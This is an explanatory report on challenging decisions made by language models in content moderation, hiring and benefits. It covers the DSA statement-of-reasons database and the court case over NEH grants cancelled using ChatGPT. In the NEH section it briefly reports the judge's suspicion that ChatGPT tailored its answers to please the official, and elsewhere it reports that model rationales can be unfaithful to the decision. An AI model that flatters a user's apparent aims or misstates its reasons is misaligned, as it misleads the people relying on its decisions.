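# Challenging decisions made by language models: appeals in content moderation, hiring and benefits

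## Decisions made by language models and what it takes to challenge one

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text until it can reply to writing with fluent writing. Companies and public bodies use these models to draft letters and answer questions. They also use them to judge people, for example when removing posts from social networks, sorting job applicants, or helping decide who receives money or care. A language model decision is an outcome for a person that a model's output determines directly, or that an employee adopts from that output without real review. Contestation is any challenge to a decision as wrong or unlawful. An appeal is a type of contestation that formally asks someone with the power to change the decision to look at it again.

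### How a language model decides

The operator gives the model a single prompt containing the rule and the person's text. For content moderation, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt that joins an instruction, the policy and the content. The model returns a label (violation or no violation), the probability of that label, and its reasoning. The paper's sample prompt also includes the user's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, so the verdict on one post can depend on the rest of the account. Putting the rules in the prompt is called "policy as prompt", a name taken from *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), and it lets an operator change the rules by editing text.

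Take an invented case. Leyla posts on a social network: "A man on the tram told my brother that immigrants are rats. Nobody spoke up." The platform's rule H2 forbids comparing people to animals because of their origin, and an exception allows users to quote such language in order to condemn it. A model receives the rule and the post and returns this record, in a format adapted from OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the manual for a moderation model that anyone can download:

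```
{
  "violation": 1,
  "rule_ids": ["H2"],
  "confidence": "high",
  "rationale": "The post compares immigrants to rats."
}
```

The 1 means that the post breaks the rule, and the platform's software deletes it. "High" is a word the model wrote in a blank, not a calculated probability.

Older moderation software uses classifiers, which developers train on thousands of posts that people have already labelled. A classifier returns a label and a score. It never receives the text of the policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains; training only fits it to what the labelled posts have in common. If a classifier had removed Leyla's post, the record might have held only "hate speech, 0.93", with no stated reason for her to dispute. A language model can supply a rule number and a sentence of explanation, but operators don't have to ask for them. OpenAI's guide also describes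 a format in which the model returns only a 0 or a 1.

Platforms run classifiers and language models side by side. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that it uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a slower reasoning model to examine. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which language models handle ambiguous cases such as sarcasm. The models also label training data, summarise evidence for human moderators and draft the explanations that users receive.

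Much of the evidence on how people fare when they challenge a decision concerns automated systems in general, and operators often do not disclose whether they use a language model or a classifier. This evidence is still relevant to language models, because a figure for "automated" removals may cover both kinds of system and because people need a notice and a competent reviewer whichever one made the decision. But error rates for one kind do not apply to the other, and neither do findings about written reasons, since a classifier does not write any.

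### Why the same case can come out differently

A language model produces its output one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can turn off this random selection by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most likely token.

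Outputs can vary even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. The lab sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. When the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

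Differences this small matter when the model is close to undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the variation negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The model will probably give an open threat the same label every time but may not do so for a quoted insult.

How often whole verdicts flip depends on the model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), on models that grade other models' answers, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.13 to 0.24% of its verdicts when it judged the same item again, against 5 to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Individual decisions can also change while a system's overall accuracy stays stable. In *BELLS-O* (2026), accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.0074 over five runs of each moderation system, but that figure doesn't show how many individual decisions changed. If a second run keeps five posts that the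 first wrongly removed, and wrongly removes five others, accuracy is the same but ten posts have a different outcome.

The operator's phrasing can also affect the decision. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in one test set. Swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" cut that to 33%, and rewording the policy cut it to 49%. For another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the rate ranged only from 16% to 24% on the same items. Both models are old, and the effect may be much smaller in current ones.

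*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may also replace a model without changing its name. A platform that reruns Leyla's case a month later may therefore be using a different model, so she needs the stored record of the original run.

### Three kinds of reasons

A model can support its decision with a free-text rationale, a quote from the person's text, or a quote from the rule. These kinds of support differ in what the person can check.

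A rationale is the explanation the model writes in its own words. Leyla can argue with it, but it need not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what produced the decision. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés and found that the decisions and their justifications often didn't match. They checked whether the stated reasons fitted the résumé and the permissions in force, not what went on inside the model. OpenAI says in its guide that a model reasons more carefully when the operator demands a rationale. That may well improve decisions, but the rationale can still be an inaccurate account of how the model reached them.

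Evidence quotes, which are passages that the model presents as copied from the person's text or from the rule, are easier to check. If the model quotes "immigrants are rats", Leyla can compare the words with her post, find that the copy is exact, and point out that the model cut off "A man on the tram told my brother that". If it quotes the prohibition in H2, she can open the platform's rules and find the exception underneath.

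This works only if the rule she can read is the same as the one in the prompt. OpenAI advises operators to compress long policies and says the best length is 400 to 600 tokens. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts 26,298 words in Meta's policies. It also reports that models that disagreed about a post tended to cite different rules. Even a rule quoted exactly may have played no part in the decision, and comparing the texts cannot rule that out.

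### The seven steps of a challenge

Reasons are one part of a longer procedure. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a 2021 model of it by Lyons and colleagues: the system decides, the person learns of the decision, she learns that she can contest it, she receives an explanation, she has a way to start a challenge, and a review follows. Access to the evidence and what happens after the review should also count as steps, which makes seven after the decision. Leyla's post goes through them as follows.

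1. Notice. The platform tells Leyla that it has removed her post, that software took the decision, and that she can appeal. Had it quietly hidden the post from other users, she would have had no occasion to object. For government decisions in the United States, *Challenging the Machine* traces the duty to give understandable notice to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. That guarantee does not bind private platforms.
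2. Reasons. The message names rule H2 and includes the rationale and both quotes. In the EU, platforms owe users a notice of this kind, called a statement of reasons. "Your post violated our community guidelines" would leave her guessing.
3. Access to the evidence. Leyla needs the post itself, which is no longer on her page, and the wording of H2 that the model received. If the prompt contained her earlier posts or her country, she needs to know that as well.
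4. A way to reply. She writes that the first sentence attributes the insult to a stranger, cites the exception, and attaches a later comment in which she condemns the man. A button marked "I disagree" could not carry any of this.
5. A reviewer able to change the result. Human review is examination by a person who has the information, time and authority to reach a different result. A moderator with ten seconds per case and the model's rationale at the top of the screen does not provide it. A second run of the same model might restore the post by luck, without anyone having considered her argument.
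6. A remedy. The platform restores the post and deletes the penalty point from her account. Speed counts here, because few people will read a post about last month's tram ride.
7. An outside body. If the platform refuses, Leyla can take the case to a court, a regulator or an independent dispute body. That body will need the post, the rule and the record of the decision, so a failure at the third step can defeat her here.

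*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature and lists insufficient notice, opaque explanations and unclear routes of appeal as persistent barriers. Each can stop a challenge before a reviewer sees it.

### Explanation, justification, recourse and contestation

People in this field tend to confuse explanation with contestability. An explanation is an account of why the model gave Leyla's post its label. Contestability is how open a decision is to challenge. According to Moreira and colleagues, an explanation gives a person understanding, and contestability gives them the power to act on it.

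*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes the other three, which are justification, recourse and contestation. Justification concerns the system as a whole. Developers and operators have to show, with tests and audits, that the platform can defend using this model on all its users' posts. Recourse is a change the person can make that would lead to a different outcome next time, such as reposting the story without the word "rats". Contestation is the claim that the decision already made was wrong.

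Advice that helps with recourse can be useless for contesting a decision. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. She can act on that, but the advice assumes that the rejection was sound. To contest it, she would want to know that she would have been interviewed if she were white. Challenges mostly rest on facts like this, which the person cannot change, so one explanation will rarely serve both purposes. Operators also cannot easily disclose every relevant fact. A model might treat white women and Black men fairly and still reject someone it would have accepted if they were a white man, and the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of protected characteristics. An operator that chooses which true explanations to release can leave out the ones that would support a challenge.

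Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. They set the bar for contestability at the lower of the two, a serious possibility of error, but on their account the person still has to find the error. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* instead puts the burden of proof on the operator, who would have to show that the decision was fair. For someone in Leyla's position, who bears the burden may matter more than the quality of the explanation, because the operator holds the prompt, the model and the logs.

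### The legal argument for a right to contest

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) makes the best-known legal argument for such a right. Kaminski and Urban observe that proposals for regulating AI in the United States concentrate on governing whole systems in advance, for instance through audits. They argue for also giving individuals a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process and adapted to AI. An audit could establish that the platform's model errs on one post in a hundred, but this would not restore Leyla's post.

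*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* sorts the possible designs by two distinctions. The first is between a contestation rule, which fixes details such as deadlines for complaints and answers beforehand, and a contestation standard, which only declares that a right exists and leaves the details to whoever applies it. The second is between a purely procedural right and one that includes substantive grounds on which a challenge must succeed. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, grants a right to contest certain automated decisions but hardly describes how it should work, so it is closer to a standard. Under a bare standard, the company whose decision is in dispute designs most of the seven steps.

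### A formal definition

A right to contest decisions does not settle which ones should be overturned. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define correct decisions in terms of the decision maker's own aims. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y = 1 if an applicant would repay and y = 0 if not; the bank cannot observe y. A decision is normatively correct if it matches y. The bank can estimate the probability of repayment from the applicant's features x (such as income and debts) and lend when the estimate exceeds a threshold τ it has chosen. A decision is epistemically correct if it matches what the true probability p(x) and the threshold imply. The actual decision is based only on a model's estimate of p(x), computed from the data the bank has on file.

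A decision is normatively contestable if it is wrong about the person, and epistemically contestable if it differs from what the person's true features warrant. Even a bank with perfect statistics will sometimes refuse an applicant who would have repaid, and that refusal is normatively contestable but epistemically correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues go on to prove that standard explanation methods fall short of either. Suppose an applicant learns that a nearly identical person got the loan. If similar people should be treated alike, the model has made a mistake somewhere in the neighbourhood, but the mistake may lie in the other person's case. (And sometimes the difference is proper, as between applicants aged 17 and 18.)

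They identify three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision:

- Equally good models disagree about the person. If seven of ten reject her and three accept her, a model picked from that group has at least an estimated 30% chance of being wrong about her, whichever answer is right.
- The data on file are wrong, and the correct data would reverse the result.
- The decision left out something relevant. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts and a version history that the detection software never received.

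They conclude from these that people should get the data held about them, a limited number of trial runs with other inputs, a report of how far comparable models disagree, and the right to submit new evidence. Huang and Grote also conclude that people should get limited trial runs. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that all this could be costly and could expose company secrets, but they question whether an operator that cannot support challenges to a decision should automate it at all.

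The calculation based on disagreement also applies to a single language model whose output varies. If ten runs on Leyla's post give seven decisions to remove it and three to keep it, the procedure errs on her post in at least roughly 30% of runs, whichever decision is correct. The rest of the framework fits lending better than moderation. Time will show whether someone repays a loan, but whether a post breaks H2 depends on how one reads H2, and the definitions take the decision maker's norms as given. Leyla's complaint is that the model misapplied the exception even though every word she relies on was already in the prompt, so it does not quite fit any of the three kinds either. To show the error, she needs the text of the rule and the words around the quote.

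## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

Leyla's case is invented because operators rarely disclose every step between a prompt and its consequences. In one real case, a court made the United States government disclose those steps. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, museums and other humanities bodies, worth over $100 million. An official had used ChatGPT to find reasons for many of the cancellations. Recipients and their associations sued, and on 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

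### From a grant description to a cancellation

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that Congress created in 1965. Outside experts, the agency's staff and an advisory council assess applications before the chairperson awards grants. The agency almost never cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of cases, and in those he described, the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

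In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include people whom institutions have historically shut out. NEH staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI and related themes as high, medium, low or "not applicable". In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They came from DOGE, the "Department of Government Efficiency" that Trump had set up to cut spending, and neither had worked in government or grant-making before joining the administration.

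Fox used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". He took the short description of each project from the agency's spreadsheet and submitted it with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The model had to start its answer with "Yes." or "No.", add a brief explanation, and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the applications or what the agency's reviewers had written about them.

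Fox copied the answers word for word into a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale", merged them with the staff ratings, and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that a model had written the rationales, but he saw that some of them gave no ground for a cancellation. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that in those cases there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent out the letters under McDonald's name.

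Officials cancelled 97% of the active grants within three days, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). They had marked 1,057 of these as DEI and cancelled the rest because the Biden administration had awarded them, sparing only about 40 grants from that period. A "No" from ChatGPT can therefore rarely have saved a grant, and a recipient who disproved a rationale might still have lost the money. ChatGPT applied the DEI label to projects that the agency's staff had cleared, but Fox and Cavanaugh had already decided what they were looking for.

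### What the model wrote

One grant would have helped to restore the Van Ostrande-Radliff House, the oldest building left in Albany, New York, from the Dutch colonial period. ChatGPT answered "Yes" to whether the project related to DEI, on the grounds that it involved "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" of that period. This description is accurate but has no bearing on DEI, since the Dutch settlers of Albany were not an excluded group.

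Another grant paid for a history called "How the City Became Plastic", about the plastics industry's campaign between 1950 and 1980 to get cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT summed up the project in one sentence and added "#DEI" without explaining how the project related to DEI. The answer was nearly 180 characters long, which exceeded the limit in the prompt.

A whaling museum wanted to design a pavilion around a full-size whale skeleton, and its description used "inclusive" as one of several adjectives for the experience. ChatGPT repeated the word and wrote that such an experience was in line with DEI principles. Anyone with both texts could have quickly shown that the DEI label was based on one word about exhibition design.

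ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, on the grounds that the series would recognise their contributions. It answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, and the reason it gave was that the programme "focuses on veterans". The obvious difference between the two projects was ethnicity. Neither group of veterans could have noticed this from its own file, because the pattern was visible only in the whole spreadsheet.

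McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but nobody tested it for the case, and the model did answer "No" to some descriptions. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. Almost any humanities project relates "at all" to culture or identity, and the model had no definition that would exclude such projects. The judge does not identify the version of ChatGPT, and a current model might do better with the same prompt.

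### What the grantees could find out

In the letter dated 1 April 2025, Fox wrote that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities", that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. The cancellation took effect the same day. Neither he nor Cavanaugh had checked whether any recipient was complying. The letter contained nothing about DEI, ChatGPT or the rationale in the spreadsheet.

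The grantees got only part of the first of the seven steps of a challenge. They knew that they had lost the money, but not that a model had played a part. Every letter gave the same reasons, which were not the ones in the spreadsheet. The grantees had no access to the evidence. Federal grant rules preserve a recipient's chance to object to certain terminations, but Fox wrote that "exceptional circumstances" ruled out the traditional notification process. He named no route of appeal within the agency. For "only urgent questions", he gave the email address of McDonald, whose own objections he and Cavanaugh had just rejected.

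None of the three men could give an objection proper human review. McDonald knew the agency's work but could not overrule DOGE, while Fox and Cavanaugh could spare any grant but had read only the descriptions. Fox and Cavanaugh were also in a hurry. Fox told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that there had been none and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

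The only step left was to go to an outside body, the courts. The first suit began on 1 May 2025, and for months the court knew little more than the grantees did. The government filed 27 documents and wrongly represented them as the complete record. They did not show how officials had chosen the grants, and none mentioned keyword searches or generative AI. In December 2025 the judge ordered the government to add to the record, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. On 6 March 2026 the American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations filed a motion that included the depositions and spreadsheets (ACLS 2026). Eleven months after the letters, recipients who had taken no part in the lawsuit could read how DOGE had chosen their grants.

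Some evidence was lost because the officials had used the messaging app Signal with messages set to delete automatically. The judge declined to impose sanctions because the plaintiffs had not shown that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence, and because they were winning without it.

### Why the plaintiffs won

The disclosures changed the case. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, before she had any of this material, McMahon thought the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech but had not yet shown that DOGE lacked authority. By May 2026 they had won on both issues, and on an unequal treatment claim they added after the disclosures.

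On free speech, she held that NEH grants fund the recipients' own expression, not a government message. Officials therefore may not withdraw a grant because they dislike the viewpoint they see in it, even if they are mistaken about that viewpoint. She counted DEI as a viewpoint. She also held that cancelling grants because the previous administration had awarded them penalised people for a perceived political association.

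The claim of unequal treatment rests on the equal protection guarantee, which requires the government to have an exceptionally strong justification for sorting people by race or religion, and a strong one for sorting them by sex. Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay". The model's rationales also referred to such groups. For example, it labelled a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in the years after the Civil War, as DEI because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox agreed under oath, saying, "It's focused on a singular race."

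The third ground was that DOGE lacked authority over the grants, because Congress gave that power to the agency's chairperson and no statute gave any to DOGE. The government's lawyers had described DOGE to the Supreme Court as purely advisory.

None of the three grounds required a grantee to show that the model had been wrong about her project. The government had argued that the recipients could not sue as a group because the court would have to examine whether each grant concerned DEI. McMahon answered that the label's accuracy did not matter, since any grant that received it was marked for termination. The whaling museum and a project directly about racial exclusion therefore won on the same grounds. The rationales helped the grantees by revealing the criterion the officials used, which was unlawful even when the model applied it correctly.

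She reads hundreds of the rationales as proof that ChatGPT classified a grant solely because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. The text alone cannot establish this, because a rationale may not give the model's actual reason for its answer. Fox's testimony makes up for much of this weakness. He had adopted the answers and defended several of them, and a court can judge an official by the reasons he accepts, however the model produced them.

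### Who answers for the model's output

The government's lawyers defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. They did not dispute that officials had picked grants for their perceived connection with DEI. They argued that the government need not subsidise every kind of speech, that an elected administration may set its own priorities, and that McDonald had made the final decisions, as he testified. The judge accepted that an administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But these grants had already been awarded, and Congress had expressly told the agency to support work on minority and tribal communities. The judge also rejected the claim that McDonald had made the final decisions, based on his email.

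The government also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing and not its own. McMahon compares this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She reasons that DOGE selected the tool, wrote the prompt, set the criterion and acted on the answers. Once officials adopt a model's classifications in an official action, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She also counted it against the government that Fox had done nothing to stop the model from discriminating by race.

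The lack of review made this conclusion easy. Fox called the model's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. McMahon found no evidence of any meaningful review. Closer review would probably not have moved the responsibility elsewhere, though, because an official who checks an answer and agrees with it has made the judgement his own. (Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the amount of human involvement matters for a different reason: it helps determine whether a person has the right to contest the decision at all.)

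### What the ruling leaves open

The judge did not forbid agencies to use language models or say how much checking would be enough. She declined to decide the claim best suited to that question. The plaintiffs argued that cancelling grants in bulk without looking at each one was arbitrary, which would allow a court to set the cancellations aside under the Administrative Procedure Act. She did not need to decide this claim because the plaintiffs had won on other grounds, and Supreme Court orders from 2025 had made it doubtful whether her court could hear it.

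The ruling does not settle whether an agency's lawful head may cancel projects based on a model's one-line answers about which ones are behind schedule, or whether the agency must tell recipients that it used a model. Its constitutional grounds also do not apply to a private platform like Leyla's or to most private employers.

The remedy is also incomplete. The government must rescind the letters, may not use the cancellations as grounds for spending the money elsewhere, and must send every affected recipient written notice of the ruling. The order does not require it to pay anyone immediately, and a grantee who wants to enforce payment may need to file a second lawsuit in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. The ruling also came late for some grantees. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft.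 The grant would have ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the judgment.

As of 8 May 2026, it was unclear whether the government would appeal (Collins 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). Its best argument on appeal may be its claim that disputes over cancelled grants are contract disputes and belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025 the Supreme Court twice sided with the government, at least in part, in emergency orders about other grants. McMahon distinguishes those orders because the plaintiffs in her case relied on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority, and did not ask her to order payment. If a higher court disagreed with her, it could overturn the judgment without considering who is responsible for a model's output.

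## The European database of statements of reasons

The humanities scholars had to sue to read the reasons in the officials' spreadsheet, but EU law gives users of online services a right to reasons without a lawsuit. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a service that restricts what someone has posted to tell that person why. Online platforms must also send a copy of the explanation to a public database.

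### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 covers hosting services, which store material that users supply. Social networks, app stores and marketplaces fall under it, and so do companies that offer cloud storage or host websites. When such a service restricts a user's material because it considers it illegal or contrary to its own terms, it owes that user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The duty applies to removing, blocking or demoting content, to stopping payments, and to suspending or closing an account. According to the text that the Court of Amsterdam (2024) quoted in a ruling against X, formerly Twitter, the statement must include at least:

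- the type of restriction and, where relevant, the countries it covers and how long it lasts;
- the facts behind the decision, including whether someone reported the content or the service acted on its own initiative;
- any use of automated means to detect the content or to take the decision;
- the law or contract term the service relied on, and why the content breaches it;
- the user's routes of challenge, such as the service's internal complaints system, an out-of-court dispute body and the courts.

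Article 17(4) also requires the information to be specific enough for the user to make effective use of those routes, so a notice can mention every item in the list and still fail to comply.

Among the seven steps of a challenge, Article 17 secures notice and reasons, and it tells the user where to complain. It does little for access to the evidence, because nothing in its list obliges a platform to give Leyla the model's output or the wording of the rule that the model received. The item on automation also appears to let a platform state that software made the decision without saying whether it was a classifier or a language model.

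Article 24(5) requires online platforms, the hosting services that also spread their users' material to the public, to send each statement of reasons to the European Commission for a public database. They must do so without undue delay, after removing any personal data. The Commission opened the database in September 2023 for the largest platforms. Article 17 has bound platforms of every size since February 2024 (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023, *The DSA Transparency Database*).

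### One entry, field by field

Suppose Leyla's platform files an entry for the post about the tram. The field names and options below come from the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the current manual for platforms. The values are invented.

```
{
  "decision_visibility": ["DECISION_VISIBILITY_CONTENT_REMOVED"],
  "decision_ground": "DECISION_GROUND_INCOMPATIBLE_CONTENT",
  "incompatible_content_ground": "Community Guidelines, Hate",
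  "incompatible_content_explanation":
      "We do not allow content that attacks people.",
  "decision_facts": "We found content that breaks our rules.",
  "category": "STATEMENT_CATEGORY_ILLEGAL_OR_HARMFUL_SPEECH",
  "content_type": ["CONTENT_TYPE_TEXT"],
  "territorial_scope": ["AT", "BE", ... "SK"],
  "content_date": "2026-11-02",
  "application_date": "2026-11-02",
  "source_type": "SOURCE_VOLUNTARY",
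  "automated_detection": "Yes",
  "automated_decision": "AUTOMATED_DECISION_FULLY",
  "puid": "a81f3c"
}
```

The first field records the removal, and others record restrictions on payments, on the service or on the account. The platform uses `decision_ground` to indicate whether it acted on illegal content or on a breach of its own terms. It then names the rule in up to 500 characters and explains the breach in up to 2,000. A link to the rule is optional when the platform relies on its own terms. `decision_facts` holds up to 5,000 characters on the circumstances of the case, and `category` offers 16 options, from animal welfare to violence.

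The two dates show how long the post was up before it was removed. `territorial_scope` lists the countries where the removal applies, here the whole EU. `source_type` shows that the platform acted on its own initiative rather than in response to a report.

Automation takes up two fields because finding a post and judging it are separate tasks. `automated_detection` is a yes or no on whether software found the post. `automated_decision` has three options: fully, partially or not automated. If software had flagged Leyla's post and a moderator had then removed it, the entry could combine "Yes" with "not automated". If another user had reported it and a model had removed it, the combination would be "No" and "fully". (One error message in the manual still treats the second field as a yes-or-no question.)

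The invented entry is valid even though its explanations would fit thousands of posts. The checks the manual describes catch missing fields, options that don't exist and duplicate identifiers, but they don't test whether the text explains anything. No field records whether a moderator, a template or a language model wrote the explanation.

The database also lacks much of what Leyla would need. It contains neither her post nor the routes for challenging the decision. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes those routes as relevant only to the person who received the statement. The database cannot be used to count language model decisions, because the schema has no field for the type of software and "fully automated" can also mean a program that compares uploaded files with a list of known illegal ones. The schema also has no field for the outcome of an appeal, and the manual describes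 no way to amend an entry, so if the platform restored Leyla's post a week later, the public record would still show a removal.

Unlike the officials' spreadsheet in the humanities case, the database contains the reasons for decisions but not the content they refer to, so an outsider can rarely tell whether a particular decision was right.

### Billions of entries, mostly about shopping

In September 2026 the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements of reasons from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

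Most statements in the database have nothing to do with speech. Using the Commission's monthly aggregates, Maynard found in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping alone files the large majority of them. It files hundreds of millions a month, almost all about product listings that Google removed as outside the scope of the service. TikTok, Facebook, Pinterest, Amazon and AliExpress file most of the rest. According to Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, the 60 largest filers account for about 99.97% of the total, and the other three hundred or so platforms for about 0.03%.

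The most common violation in the Commission's ranking, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", fits this picture. This label replaced "Scope of platform service" when the Commission revised the schema on 1 July 2025. The 43% depends so heavily on how one shopping service labels its delistings that it is a poor guide to how often software alone removes a post from a social network. Eight large social networks filed about 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. At that rate, their statements would make up roughly a sixth of the current total.

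In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions on their own terms rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most people who want to challenge a decision therefore have to argue about a platform's rule, and they need to know which one.

### What researchers found in the entries

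Two early studies found that platforms mostly cited their terms without specifying the provision. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined whether the schema reflected Article 17 and whether the largest platforms complied with it. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353.12 million records that eight social networks filed in the first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own reports. Both studies also found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation elsewhere but did not mark their entries that way. Both predate the 2025 schema.

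Other researchers have since used language models to match TikTok's statements with clauses in its terms. This can make a vague entry easier to read, but the match is an outsider's guess, and TikTok may have relied on a different clause.

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, asked what the database makes observable, meaning open to continuous scrutiny rather than disclosed only once. They analysed 439 million statements from 25 September 2023 to 25 January 2024, covering eight platforms (X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Pinterest and LinkedIn). Platforms applied 99% of the decisions uniformly across the EU or the wider European Economic Area, and only TikTok, YouTube and X reported restrictions specific to certain countries. Automated decisions were faster and more uniform than manual ones, which more often applied to particular countries.

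That link between automation and speed is a correlation. Platforms may automate the plainest cases and leave the difficult ones to people, in which case we can learn little from the figures about how software and moderators would compare on the same post. The study does establish that outsiders can detect broad patterns like these without a platform's cooperation.

It also found that platforms don't have to record the language of the content, so researchers cannot use the entries to test whether automated moderation treats posts in smaller languages, such as Estonian or Maltese, worse than posts in English. The language field is still optional in the current schema.

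*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the most recent check. Large platforms also publish periodic transparency reports with total numbers of decisions, and since July 2025 these reports have had to follow a common template. The study compares all 630.27 million statements that the eight networks filed for the second half of 2025 with the reports for the same six months. The table gives the decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, in millions, and its two columns should match.

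| Platform | Entries in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

If YouTube's report is right, the database lacks more than 99% of these decisions on its users' videos and comments. X files entries only for content it treats as illegal, not for content it restricts under its own rules. The researchers suspect that platforms produce the entries and the reports through partly separate processes. Some of the difference between them may come from how each process counts an action.

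The automation fields are no more reliable. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none, yet it dated nearly all its decisions to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci consider implausibly fast for manual work. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no entries as fully automated. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions as partly automated, with no automation in detection, while its report gave very high levels of solely automated action. Part of the problem may be that platforms interpret "fully" and "partially" differently, and the researchers ask the Commission for explicit definitions. Until it provides them, users cannot rely on the label to tell whether a person reviewed their case.

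Entries can also arrive late. The median delay between decision and filing was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. The researchers gave X's database entries 1.00, the lowest score on a scale from 1 to 5, and its transparency reports 4.67. Facebook and Instagram received 4.29 for their entries. The scores depend on how the researchers judged the weight of each fault, but X's gaps are so large that other weights would hardly change its ranking.

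Unlike the database, the reports also give precision, the share of software-flagged items that broke the rules. By the platforms' own count, precision for the half-year ranged from 0.86 for user content on YouTube to 0.998 on X. A precision of 0.86 means that about one in seven flagged items was flagged by mistake.

### Who can use the database

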